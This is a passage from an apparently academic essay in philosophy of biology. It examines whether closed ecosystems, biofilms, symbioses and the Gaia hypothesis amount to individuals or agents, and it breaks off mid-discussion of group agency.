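Dussault raised the general problem in 2019. A fungus that releases extra nitrogen also helps its competitors, because the plants it feeds drop more leaves for all decomposers, just as the shrub makes a hillside damper for any plant. These benefits maintain decomposers as a group rather than that particular fungus.

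The proponents accept the point and rely on the 2014 definition's requirement that a function be a precise effect. One way to meet that requirement is to look for benefits that return to the species that produced them. The orchid and the moth are a clear case because each depends on the other for survival. But specialised pairs are the small systems that Lean already accepts. Lean also notes that most ecological networks are asymmetrical, as when a tree relies on an insect that doesn't rely on the tree. Asymmetry within a pair doesn't rule out a longer loop through other species, but someone would have to find that loop.

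The other way is to treat whole functional groups as the members of the closed set, as with the loop of plants and decomposers in almost any forest. Such a loop can survive a large turnover of species, as long as the newcomers take over the same roles. Only the roles persist, however, and the loop does nothing to secure the survival of any one species. Closure is therefore probably uncommon among particular species but may be widespread among broad functional groups. The two sides disagree partly because they have different units in mind.

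### A simulated community

Peck and Heiss (2021), in *Can constraint closure provide a generalized understanding of community dynamics in ecosystems?*, approached the question with a simulation. They treated Vellend's four processes as constraints on the "flow of species" through a community, and added mutualism and ecological disturbance. The simulated species, which stand for groups with similar traits, occupy cells that represent niches. Each cell has a score N and each species a preferred score s, and the probability that the species goes extinct there is

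p = |N − s|.

A species that prefers 0.5 thus has a probability of 0.2 in a cell with a score of 0.7. Species can move only to neighbouring cells, and each cell holds a limited number of species.

Peck and Heiss switched the six processes on and off in all 64 combinations. They varied the other settings across 2,000 replications and ran each simulation for 500 steps, where each step represents the average time a species takes to go extinct. The average probability of extinction stayed at its starting level with no process active and was lowest with all six active. Evenness within cells peaked with three active processes, which Peck and Heiss take to be the minimum for closure. The number of kinds of species in a cell was lowest at three and then rose again.

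The match with three is weak evidence. Evenness, as described, is highest when all the species in a cell are of one kind, so the peak in evenness and the dip in variety may largely be the same result. The definition of closure also doesn't require three constraints, since two that depend on each other satisfy it. Selection was among the strongest influences on extinction risk, but we would expect that in any model where poorly adapted species die out, whether or not anything in it is closed.

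Peck and Heiss acknowledge that their model is not conclusive. Its main limitation is that the modellers switched each process on by hand, so nothing in the model makes dispersal depend on drift, or mutualism on speciation. The results suggest that several processes together can stabilise a community, but they can't show that the processes maintain one another. To show that, a simulation would need constraints that decay unless other constraints in the set renew them.

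## Why is a closed ecosystem not thereby an individual?

Montévil and Mossio use closure to draw the boundary between a living system and its environment. On this view, a closed ecosystem has a boundary just as a cell does, so it seems to be an individual. El-Hani and colleagues endorse Moreno and Mossio's conjecture that closure defines biological individuality, and they call ecosystems individuals, though weak ones that are less cohesive than organisms.

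"Closure without individuality" is therefore an interpretation of this literature, not a thesis stated in it. Nunes-Neto and colleagues also treated the matter as unfinished in a 2018 abstract, where they listed the individuality of ecological systems among the points they aimed to elaborate.

The reading is defensible because "individual" has stronger and weaker senses. El-Hani and colleagues count any closed biological system as an individual to some degree. The common-sense notion is much stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* describes it as the idea of a physically bounded, fairly well-integrated, autonomous agent, such as an alligator or a whale. A sense between these two is more useful here, in which an individual marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity and counts as one thing. Individuality in this sense is one of the three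 conditions for being a minimal agent, and closure alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Counting closed sets

Montévil and Mossio use the term "overall closure" for a set that meets the two basic conditions for closure, but these conditions can't be used to distinguish one system from two.

If two sets, A and B, each meet the conditions, their union A ∪ B does too, even if A and B never interact. Every member of A still depends on a member of A and has a member of A that depends on it, and both are in A ∪ B. The same holds for every member of B.

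The simplest case has two separate loops, where each arrow stands for a dependence in both directions:

Loop A: a1 ⇄ a2

Loop B: b1 ⇄ b2

Here {a1, a2}, {b1, b2} and {a1, a2, b1, b2} all have overall closure, so the conditions don't determine whether there are one, two or three systems. Any combination of one or more separate loops has overall closure, so n loops give 2ⁿ − 1 closed sets. If a square metre of forest held ten bromeliads, each with a single closed loop in its pool, it would contain 1,023 closed sets.

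By the same argument, overall closure is very easy to achieve. If the organs of each animal in a zoo form a closed set, so do the organs of all the animals together, even though the animals live in separate cages. Calling an ecosystem closed is therefore informative only if the dependences run between organisms or species, not just within them. This matters because El-Hani and colleagues state only the two basic conditions when they apply closure to ecosystems.

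The four-member set above fails Montévil and Mossio's test for strict closure because it splits into two closed sets. A set that contains a smaller closed set can still pass, as long as the remaining members don't form a closed set too. In the carbon example, plants and decomposers form a closed pair, which leaves only the herbivores, and a single constraint can't be closed. So if herbivores belong to the set, the three groups together are strictly closed. The same is true of any closed set of three members, because a closed set needs at least two members and three are too few to make two such sets.

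An ecosystem therefore meets the stronger requirement automatically when it is described as three functional groups, but may well fail it when described species by species. Suppose a forest contains an orchid and a moth that depend on each other, and the other species would still form a closed set without them. The forest then splits into two closed sets, even if the orchid also depends on fungi in the soil.

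Organisms face the same problem. Montévil and Mossio note that living systems usually contain closed subsets, because many constraints depend on the same few things, such as the cell membrane. The heart and lungs, for example, depend on each other. If the remaining organs also form a closed set, the body splits into two closed sets and isn't strictly closed itself. To avoid this, Montévil and Mossio call the relation between heart and lungs "mutual dependence" and reserve "closure" for the set of all mutually dependent constraints in a system. But then nobody can test whether a system splits without already knowing which set is the whole.

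A better test might be whether every constraint in the set depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. Two separate loops fail this test, while a body presumably passes it. The test also allows counting, because any two passing sets that share a member merge into one. A forest could pass too, if loops of dependence connect all its species. The problem of counting therefore shows that the two basic conditions aren't enough to make an ecosystem an individual, but it doesn't rule out that ecosystems are individuals.

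### Organisms inside larger closed systems

If the whole forest is one closed system, it is unclear whether the organisms in it are closed too. Montévil and Mossio ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints, the "maximally closed system". So when two single-celled organisms come to depend directly on each other, only the pair is closed. Organisms depend on one another so often that this rule would deny closure to most of them. Montévil and Mossio recognise that this would be a serious weakness and offer two ways to avoid it.

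One approach is to measure the "tendency to closure", which is how densely dependences are packed together in space. The measurement starts with a small volume V inside one cell and, as V grows, counts K(V), the number of dependences within V that belong to the larger closed system. The table shows an invented case in which each cell has 12 internal dependences and 2 more span both cells.

| What the volume includes | K(V) | Increase |
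|---|---|---|
| The first cell | 12 | 12 |
| The first cell and the gap beside it | 12 | 0 |
| Both cells | 26 | 14 |

The count rises inside each cell and stops rising in the gap, so the cells remain distinguishable even though only the pair is closed. Montévil and Mossio also sort the dependences by spatial scale, which separates the 2 shared ones from the 24 internal ones. On this approach, the extent to which symbionts (organisms of different species living in close association) keep their boundaries is a matter of degree. They expect the tendency to closure to be higher in a single-celled organism with a nucleus than in one cell of an animal, and higher in a bacterium than in a colony of bacteria.

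The method needs some prior idea of where the cells are, because someone has to choose the starting volume. In a forest, it would probably pick out the trees and beetles much more clearly than the forest itself. The count would jump at each organism, while the dependences between species would be spread thinly over a large area. Those dependences might also extend beyond the forest, since pollinators and seeds cross its edge.

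Their other solution is to separate levels of organisation. A single cell in the lining of an organ makes a negligible difference to the body, but many cells together give a blood vessel its shape. The constraint is therefore the tissue, not the cell. Each cell can have its own closure while the tissue belongs to the closed organisation of the body. Montévil and Mossio suggest that ecosystems could be a further level of this kind. One oak, for example, makes little difference to a forest's supply of nutrients, but the whole population of oaks may make a large difference. Each oak would then keep its own closure, while the population would be part of the forest's closure.

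This solution doesn't fit the bromeliad pool very well, because the pool has only one bromeliad and that plant's contribution is far from negligible. But this also makes the pool a better candidate for an individual than most ecosystems. If the pool is closed, one of its members makes the wall that holds it together, much as a cell makes its own membrane. The edge of a lake or a forest usually depends more on the shape of the land, the soil and the climate, which are boundary conditions unless the ecosystem maintains them.

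### Boundaries and self-sufficiency

Even a bromeliad pool depends on rain and fallen leaves from outside. Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, argues that such needs don't undermine closure. Even if a system isn't self-sufficient, it specifies its own functional boundary if the dependences among its constraints determine which constraints belong to it.

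Bich's example, based on an idea of Kauffman's, is a hypothetical pair of catalysts from before life began. Each catalyst speeds up the production of the other. The pair is closed, but it can't build a compartment, so its molecules might drift apart in open water. Tiny pores in a rock could keep them together, serving as a boundary condition like the basin of a rock pool.

Bich distinguishes ecosystems from organisms by functional integration, which concerns how the parts control one another. Parts that only supply one another with materials are coupled but not integrated. Parts are integrated if one directly controls a process that produces another controlling part.

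Many land plants, for example, live with fungi in their roots. The fungus receives carbon from the plant and provides nitrogen and phosphate in return. This exchange alone would make the two only coupled, but Bich reports that both partners also control how the surface between them develops inside the plant's root cells, so they are partly integrated.

Most ecological relations are looser. A beaver that dams a stream changes the conditions in which fish live but doesn't control the processes inside the fish. The table compares loosely connected systems like this with more integrated ones.

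| System | How the members affect one another | Functional integration |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of catalysts | Each controls the reaction that produces the other | Direct, but with only two parts and no compartment |
| Biofilm (a colony of microbes in a shared slime) | Cells exchange nutrients, signals, enzymes and DNA | Partial |
| Plants joined by a fungal network | Each plant and the fungus control the surface where they meet | Partial between plant and fungus, probably weaker between one plant and another |
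| Typical ecosystem | Organisms change one another's food supply and surroundings | Low |
| Organism | Parts control one another's production and repair | High |

A system can have either integration or self-sufficiency without the other. The catalysts are integrated but can't keep themselves together, whereas a forest may recycle many of its own nutrients even though its species mostly affect one another from outside. Proponents of ecosystem-level closure compare ecosystems to sets of catalysts because both rely heavily on external conditions. The comparison is weaker for integration, because the catalysts directly control each other's production.

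Organisms can also become integrated without losing their own closure. Bich describes a parasitic crustacean, *Cymothoa exigua*, that cuts the blood vessels in a fish's tongue. The tongue falls off, and the parasite attaches to the stub and serves as the new tongue. On Bich's account, the parasite performs a function in the fish, but the fish and the parasite can each still be closed.

### What a shared membrane adds

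*Functional integration and individuality in prokaryotic collective organisations* (Militello, Bich and Moreno, 2020) compares two bacterial associations, biofilms and a bacterium living inside another bacterium, which illustrate what it takes for an association to become an individual.

A biofilm begins when cells attach to a surface. They multiply and secrete a matrix of sugars, proteins, DNA and other molecules, which holds them together. Channels in the matrix distribute nutrients and remove waste. The cells also coordinate through quorum sensing, in which they release signalling molecules and switch on certain genes once the concentration passes a threshold. Later the matrix breaks down and the cells disperse.

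Militello and colleagues find that these controls work only over short and medium distances. No single constraint acts on the whole biofilm the way hormones in the blood can act on an animal's whole body. The matrix also only weakly controls what enters and leaves, and the cells are still autonomous enough to leave and live elsewhere.

The other case is *Moranella*, a bacterium that lives inside the bacterium *Tremblaya*, which lives in special cells of insects called mealybugs. *Tremblaya* has lost so many genes that its genome is only 138,927 base pairs long, about a quarter as long as *Moranella*'s. *Tremblaya* relies on *Moranella* for all its ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most work in a cell. Neither bacterium has a complete pathway for making amino acids, so they pool their enzymes and intermediate products.

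They also exchange proteins and RNA that control basic processes in each other's cells. It isn't certain how such large molecules get out of *Moranella*. One hypothesis is that sudden changes in the concentration of the surrounding fluid briefly open holes in its membrane.

*Tremblaya*'s membrane surrounds both bacteria and controls what enters and leaves. Militello and colleagues conclude that this kind of engulfment is required for strong, obligatory integration between different bacteria. The evidence is limited because they know of only one case that has remained stable over evolutionary time. Engulfment also doesn't make the pair self-sufficient, since neither bacterium can live outside the mealybug.

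Researchers disagree even about whether biofilms are individuals. Ereshefsky and Pedroso, and separately Doolittle, count multispecies biofilms as individuals because the matrix lets the cells face the environment together and because the biofilm can reproduce. Clarke objects that most interactions take place over distances much smaller than the whole biofilm, and that the biofilm can't pass on inherited differences as a unit because bacteria come and go. Militello and colleagues suggest that the underlying reason is the bacteria's autonomy and the lack of control over the biofilm as a whole.

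By these standards, most ecosystems have a weaker claim to individuality than biofilms do. Their members usually share no matrix or common signalling system like quorum sensing. A pollinator or a predator can often move to another ecosystem and reproduce there.

### When partners merge

Species can become more dependent on each other, though. *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment* (Hernández and Vecchi, 2019) examines how organisms come to rely on others during their lives, and whether closure then belongs to each partner or to the partnership.

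Hernández and Vecchi's first case is *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most abundant bacteria in the sea. It has lost the genes for an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, a chemical that can kill a pure culture in a few hours. It survives because other microbes remove the hydrogen peroxide from the water. *Prochlorococcus* can't live without these microbes, but they don't need it, so Hernández and Vecchi conclude that each partner is closed separately. The case shows that an organism can depend completely on others without forming a larger closed system with them.

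A green sea slug, *Elysia chlorotica*, is harder to classify. It eats the alga *Vaucheria* but keeps the alga's chloroplasts, which make food from sunlight, working in its own gut cells. It can live on this food for several months. Hernández and Vecchi say the chloroplasts have a gene for only one of twelve essential photosynthetic enzymes, and think the slug makes some of the missing proteins using genes its ancestors acquired from the alga. The chloroplasts also seem to lose two of their four membrane layers, which may help proteins enter.

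Hernández and Vecchi describe this as a merging of two systems of constraints. In Montévil and Mossio's example of symbiosis, each cell is more complex than the organisation the two share. Hernández and Vecchi argue that the reverse is true of the slug and its chloroplasts, so it makes more sense to attribute closure to the partnership. They treat the tendency to closure as a scale from loose partnerships to new kinds of organism.

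Their conclusion depends on whether the slug maintains the chloroplasts. If the chloroplasts just keep working for a long time with the proteins they brought, they are more like a store of food than a partner. Even if the slug maintains them, the alga isn't part of the loop, because it gains nothing from being eaten. Each new generation of slugs also has to collect its own chloroplasts.

Organisms that depend on each other, such as bees and flowers or trees and decomposers, rarely take over the production of each other's internal parts. Their dependence can form a closed loop while they remain separate organisms.

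### Organism, coincidence or weak individual

Ecologists argued about whether communities are individuals long before anyone applied closure of constraints to them. In 1916, the botanist Frederic Clements compared the plant community to an organism that develops towards a mature form. The comparison has some force, as when vegetation regrows after a fire. It often passes through a recognisable series of stages and ends up much as it was before, which looks like growth or healing.

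Gleason held instead that a community is a collection of species that happened to arrive and were able to live there. This view can also explain the recovery after a fire. If the climate and nearby seed sources stay the same, similar species will probably return in a similar order without anything directing the recovery as a whole. Clements's comparison would be more convincing if something in the community detected the damage and coordinated the repair. Proponents of ecosystem-level closure say that ecosystems typically lack such regulation, and they reject the idea that ecosystems are superorganisms.

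Gleason's view is a bigger problem for the individuality of ecosystems than for their closure. If each species has its own range, the dependencies between species may not end at any shared boundary, and ecologists may be partly choosing where one ecosystem ends.

In 2014, the philosopher Philippe Huneman argued that ecosystems have a weak form of individuality. El-Hani and colleagues adopt this description and hold that individuality comes in degrees, from a set of books on a shelf, which isn't an individual at all, to a human being. This approach suits cases such as the biofilm and the sea slug, where a yes-or-no answer would hide important differences.

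El-Hani and colleagues suggest measuring how open a system is by the ratio of constraints inside its closed set to one-way constraints linking it to other systems. The lower the ratio, the more open the system and the less of an individual it is. A pool with 6 constraints in its closed set and 12 links to other systems would have a ratio of 0.5. They say the idea needs more work. One problem is that the ratio ignores how strongly the constraints control one another. Two loosely coupled species with one outside link would have a ratio of 2 and so count as more of an individual than the pool, however tightly integrated the pool was.

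An individual also has to remain the same individual over time. El-Hani and colleagues propose that a system does so if it keeps a similar pattern of dependences, an equivalent set of functional roles, or both. A forest could then replace most of its species and still be the same forest. But two forests on different continents might have the same roles without being the same forest, so the proposal also needs continuity over time, which El-Hani and colleagues provide by looking for overlap between successive stages of the system.

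Hernández and Vecchi go further and argue that only the circular pattern of dependence has to stay fixed. They acknowledge that this may not be enough to establish individuality.

Whether to call a system a "weak individual" or "closed but not an individual" is partly a choice of words. Two ecologists could agree about every dependence in a bromeliad pool and still describe it differently, because only one of them thinks the whole pool marks itself off from its surroundings when a single member makes the tank.

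## Why does closure not make a collective an agent?

An agent has to act as well as persist. A bromeliad pool could be closed, and even count as one thing, without acting. Rain fills it, leaves fall into it and adult insects fly off, and the definition of closure doesn't require the pool to control any of this.

How much more than closure an agent needs depends on the definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which would probably include a thermostat. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that most such definitions rely on words like "perceive", "act" and "goal", which need explaining just as much as "agent" does. They began with a plainer description, that an agent does something by itself, according to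 some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they drew three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. A system that meets all three is a minimal agent.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

Their clearest case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It moves in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so it drifts towards higher concentrations.

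An individual is a system that distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another observer, without end. A bacterium doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary because it makes and repairs its own membrane.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is itself a source of its exchange with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring this by the energy that a system spends, but a gliding bird spends very little and is still steering. They also considered statistical measures of influence. For most of the way down, however, a person who dives off a cliff moves much like a person who falls. They settled on the idea that an agent modulates the exchange. If S is the state of the system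 and E the state of its environment, then

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

Q stands for the conditions under which the two affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side changes the other. The last equation breaks the symmetry because, during some period T, the system changes p, which is part of those conditions. The diver does this at take-off, when a few muscle movements replace solid ground with free fall. The bacterium does it whenever it switches between running and tumbling, which changes how much sugar will reach it. A system doesn't have to do this all the time to be an agent.

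Normativity means that the system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. For example, a bacterium can swim the wrong way and starve, and its own metabolism makes that a failure, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues tested the conditions on several cases.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
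| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Judgments about agency apply to particular interactions. A kitten is an agent when it hunts, but not when its mother pulls it closer to keep it warm.

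Barandiaran and colleagues then gave a definition meant to produce all three properties. They define an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the network. The network must also modulate its exchange with the environment in ways that help maintain it. The first requirement is almost the definition of closure, applied to processes instead of constraints. On their view, it already provides individuality and normativity, so a closed system might lack only modulation.

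This definition counts too many things as individuals. Two bacteria that never interact would meet it as a pair as well as separately, so, like the basic conditions for closure, it doesn't determine how many systems there are.

### Who controls a forest's exchange with the air?

It is therefore uncertain whether a closed ecosystem is an individual. There is a stronger case that it has a standard to meet, since its members persist only if enough pollination, decomposition and so on takes place. But an ecosystem that meets this standard because of a run of good weather is in the same position as the kitten. The remaining question is whether the ecosystem itself adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings.

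A collective with closure can be fragile and need energy without becoming an agent, because its members can do all the work of seeking energy and avoiding harm. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an organism's fragility and constant need for energy lead "sooner or later" to interactional asymmetry, because the organism has to seek out energy and avoid harm. A forest is also fragile and needs energy, but its members can meet these needs individually. In a drought, for example, each tree controls its own water loss by closing the pores in its leaves. The forest as a whole then loses less water, but only because its total is the sum of what the trees lose.

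Animals and bacteria also act through their parts, but what one part does can affect the whole organism. When the motors that drive a bacterium's flagella (its whip-like tails) reverse, the entire cell turns, which changes what reaches every part of it. In a forest, by contrast, an oak that closes its pores hardly affects what the beech next to it takes in.

The bromeliad pool is again the hardest case, because one plant's leaves determine how much rain reaches every animal in the tank. If the plant moved its leaves whenever the water ran low, one member would be adjusting the whole pool's exchange with its surroundings. Whether the pool or only the plant was an agent would then depend on how much the plant's response relied on the other members.

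Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, describe ecosystems as "devoid of agency", although ecosystems contain organisms that are agents. They say this in passing and don't analyse an ecosystem, but it follows from their general view. They argue that maintaining one's own organisation isn't enough for agency, because an agent must also change its environment to its own benefit. It must also anticipate outcomes and choose among options, which are demanding requirements for a bacterium. They also think machines are unlikely to meet the requirements for agency, partly because an AI system doesn't produce its own hardware, and they attribute its apparent agency to the people who made it.

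Neither closure nor agency requires self-sufficiency. Moreno argues that biological autonomy is compatible with collaboration and symbiosis. An ecosystem seems not to qualify as an agent because nothing in it appears to regulate its reliance on outside supplies on behalf of the whole.

### Regulation and stability

Ecosystems often recover from disturbances, which can make it look as if something governs them. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) distinguish two ways a living system can recover from a disturbance.

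One is dynamic stability, in which a disturbance spreads through the network and the existing parts absorb it. A common example is a chain of reactions whose end product, N, slows down the enzyme that starts the chain. If N builds up, it blocks more of the enzyme and the cell makes less N. If N runs short, the enzyme is released and production rises. This is negative feedback, which many biologists would call regulation. Bich and colleagues don't, because the response depends only on how much of each substance is present, with no separate controller. They also distinguish feedback from closure, because a feedback loop can run through a single constraint, whereas closure needs several that maintain one another.

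The other way is regulation by a dedicated part of the system, for which Bich and colleagues set five requirements:

1. The system's basic organisation produces the regulator.
2. The regulator's activity is decoupled from that organisation, so it doesn't simply rise and fall with the rates at which the system makes and uses up materials.
3. A specific change inside or outside the system triggers the regulator, rather than a change in how much of the regulator there is.
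4. The regulator's function is to shift the system from one way of working to another.
5. The new way of working copes with the change.

The swimming bacterium meets all five. It makes a receptor and a signalling protein called CheY. When the receptor detects a relevant change in the water, CheY gains a phosphate group, leaves the receptor and binds to the flagellar motor. The motor switches from counter-clockwise to clockwise, and the run becomes a tumble. The cell's metabolism supplies the parts and the energy, but the motor's direction depends on CheY's chemical state rather than its amount.

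Regulation is valuable because stability alone works less well as a system grows. A response that has to spread through many local interactions can be slow and may not lead to the state that suits the disturbance. Bich and colleagues make this argument about cells, but it should apply even more to a forest, where a change may take years to pass from one species to another.

Regulation differs from agency. A cell that switches from digesting one sugar to another is regulating its internal chemistry. Bich and colleagues use the term "adaptive agency" when the regulator acts on functions that deal with the environment, such as swimming.

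Here *Biological regulation* seems to disagree with Barandiaran and colleagues, who say in a footnote to *Defining Agency* that the modulation must come from the system as a whole and can't belong to a subsystem in charge of regulation. They worry that a subsystem with a fixed norm, insensitive to the agent's current state, would be like an outside influence on the agent. The papers' bacterial examples differ too. In *Defining Agency* the swimming depends on the state of the cell's metabolism, while *Biological regulation* uses the classical model, in which the cell controls its movement independently of metabolism. Few ecosystems are likely to qualify as agents if agency needs a dedicated regulator, but more might if a response spread across the whole system is enough.

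### Bees that bite leaves

El-Hani and other proponents of ecosystem-level closure say that ecosystems typically lack the agency and regulation that organisms have. Yet Sfara and El-Hani suggested in 2023 that some ecosystems may show adaptive regulation. The suggestion is part of their theory of ecosystem health, adapted from work on organisms. A malfunction is "relevant" if it threatens the self-maintenance of the whole. An organism is healthy if it has no relevant malfunctions, or if regulation compensates for them. For example, some people with a heart valve that bulges the wrong way never have symptoms, because the heart muscle has adapted.

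Sfara and El-Hani think ecosystems can stay healthy in similar ways. Sometimes a change does no harm and needs no response, as with devil's claw, a Mexican plant that now grows wild in parts of Australia without greatly altering its surroundings. At other times something compensates for the change. When pollen is scarce, some bumblebees bite the leaves of plants that haven't flowered, which hastens flowering, so the bees have food and can go on pollinating. In a hypothetical example, weeds spread in a New Zealand ecosystem, but the plants there release chemicals that stunt the weeds' roots and so keep growing and reproducing themselves.

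The table compares these cases with the bacterium.

| Question | Swimming bacterium | Leaf-biting bumblebee | Weed-suppressing plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system produce the regulator? | Yes | In part, since the bees live on its flowers | In part, since the plant needs other members |
| Does a specific change trigger it? | Yes, a change in sugar | Yes, a shortage of pollen | Only if the plant releases the chemicals in response to weeds |
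| Does it shift how the rest works? | Yes, from running to tumbling | Yes, it brings flowering forward | Perhaps, by holding back a competitor |
| Does it adjust the whole system's exchange with its surroundings? | Yes | No | No |

The bee's biting could count as a dedicated regulator, even though the bee is also the pollinator and so belongs to the organisation that it supposedly regulates. This would be like treating a bacterium's receptor as the regulator instead of the whole bacterium.

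A more serious difference is that the bee is a living thing with its own needs, whereas the bacterium's receptor lasts only as long as the cell maintains it. The bee bites because it is short of food, and would presumably do so even if early flowering exposed the plants to frost and left them with fewer seeds. Sfara and El-Hani locate the regulation in the bee's behaviour, which they treat as one of the ecosystem's constraints. They also attribute what they call normative capacity, the ability to adjust to changing surroundings, to organisms and not to the ecosystem. On that reading, the ecosystem contains regulators and benefits from them but is not itself a regulator, so the apparent conflict with El-Hani's other work is small.

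The biting changes a relation between two members of the ecosystem, but it doesn't alter what the ecosystem takes in or gives out, except perhaps incidentally. So even if it counts as regulation by the ecosystem, it would be internal regulation, like a cell's switch between sugars.

One of their examples of an unhealthy ecosystem is the Caribbean island of Redonda, where nothing in the ecosystem compensated for a disturbance. People brought black rats and goats there in the late 1500s. The animals destroyed nearly all the trees and most of the ground plants, and almost wiped out at least four species of lizard. Vegetation and invertebrates began to recover quickly after a restoration programme started in 2017. So the ecosystem had some capacity to recover, but people had to correct the disturbance from outside.

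### Does closure set a standard at all?

So far, closure could still give an ecosystem a standard for how its parts ought to work. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, argues that closure doesn't supply such a standard, even in organisms. The paper criticises the argument, used by Mossio, Bich and others, that the parts of a closed system ought to work in a certain way because otherwise the system would cease to exist.

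Corti compares this with an argument about rain. If the sun didn't warm a body of water, there would be no rain from it. Nobody concludes that the sun ought to warm the water. The sun even resembles a constraint on the rain. The obvious reply is that the sun doesn't depend on the rain, so the two aren't closed. Corti then considers a closed pair:

1. C2 exists only if C1 does its work.
2. C1 exists only if C2 does its work.
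3. So if either stops working, both disappear.
4. So each ought to do its work.

Steps 1 to 3 describe causes and effects. Closure adds that the causes lie inside the system, but Corti sees no reason why that should turn a description into an "ought". Replacing "exist" with "be produced" or "be maintained" doesn't help, because these are causal notions too. Saying that the parts are inconceivable without each other doesn't help either, because that would be a norm only in the thin sense in which the word "mother" requires a child.

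Corti suspects that the argument seems convincing because we tend to think it good that living things exist, or because we describe them with verbs we usually apply to people. A defender could add the premise that a system's existence has value, but would have to argue for it separately, and the norm might then no longer rest on natural facts alone. A defender could instead stipulate that a closed system's conditions of existence count as its norms, if doing so helps to explain something.

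The critique is convincing against the claim that a bee or an enzyme ought to do anything, but it is less damaging to the more modest claim that the bacterium can succeed or fail. The bacterium's metabolism determines how much sugar it needs to survive, whatever anyone thinks about it, and its swimming either secures that amount or doesn't. Someone can call this success or failure without believing that the bacterium has a reason to survive. But Corti could answer that there is also a fact about how much warmth the rain needs. Calling only the bacterium's requirement a standard would then need defending.

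Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still holds that self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium ground a distinct kind of causation, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. Corti challenges defenders of this view to justify these replacements.

If Corti is right, closure alone guarantees none of the three conditions. This is as true of organisms as of ecosystems, so it doesn't explain why a bacterium would be an agent and a forest wouldn't. A stipulation could explain the difference, such as reserving the word "norm" for requirements that a system regulates itself to meet. That would include the bacterium and exclude most forests.

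### The living planet

The biosphere is the best candidate for a collective that adjusts its own exchange with its surroundings. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Critics asked how organisms could do this without foresight. In 1983 Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered with Daisyworld, a model of an imaginary planet that has only black and white daisies and orbits a slowly brightening sun.

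White daisies reflect 75% of the sunlight that reaches them, black daisies 25% and bare ground 50%. If w, b and g are the shares of the surface that each covers, the planet reflects

A = 0.75w + 0.25b + 0.5g.

While the sun is dim, black daisies have the advantage because they absorb more heat, and as they spread they warm the planet. As the sun brightens, the cooler white daisies take over. If they cover 60% of the surface and the rest is bare, the planet reflects 65% of the light (45% from the daisies and 20% from the bare ground), compared with 50% without daisies. The temperature stays in a range that suits the daisies until the sun becomes too bright.

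No daisy in Daisyworld acts for the planet, yet the planet's exchange with its surroundings changes in a way that keeps daisies alive. This appears to satisfy the modulation part of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't meet Bich and colleagues' requirements for regulation. Only the number of daisies of each colour responds to the brighter sun, so this is dynamic stability. The daisies also don't form a closed pair, because the white ones can survive under a bright sun without the black ones. Daisyworld therefore shows that a collective can stabilise its environment without closure.

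In 2021, Sergio Rubin, Tomas Veloz and Pedro Maldonado argued that feedback isn't what makes something alive, and asked instead whether the Earth produces itself. In a simplified network of the planet's chemical reactions, they found self-producing sets of substances that matched recognisable stages of the Earth's history. They took this as support for treating Gaia as a self-producing system, and suggested that such a system might also be autonomous and able to anticipate.

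Their method, chemical organisation theory, uses "closed" in a different sense. A set of substances is closed if reactions among its members produce nothing outside the set, and it maintains itself if the reactions can replace whatever they use up. The water cycle would also pass these tests, which don't show that organisms and other constraints maintain one another. The Earth's outer boundary also depends mainly on gravity, which no organism maintains.

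The case for Gaia would be much stronger if one planet combined the two results, so that its constraints maintained one another and also adjusted how much sunlight it absorbed. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition would then give some reason to call the planet an agent, even though it had no dedicated regulator. Anyone who found that absurd would have to require a dedicated regulator, as Bich and colleagues do. But the planet would be an agent because it adjusted how much sunlight it absorbed, which closure doesn't guarantee.

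### Groups that make decisions

These arguments all base agency on how a system maintains itself, whereas most philosophers of action start from intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intention, and the standard theory explains intention in terms of causation by the agent's mental states. The entry adds that some beings seem to be agents without being capable of intentional action, so the bacterium could still count as an agent.

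In their book *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit analyse groups using an approach close to the standard one. For them, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that set out how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A company or a court can have these through its procedures for forming judgements and aims.

List and Pettit use a voting problem to show why such a group's judgements can't always be just a summary of what its members think. Suppose three trustees of a nature reserve agree to put up a fence if and only if an orchid is declining and grazing is the cause.

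| Trustee | Is the orchid declining? | Would grazing explain a decline? | Should we build the fence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

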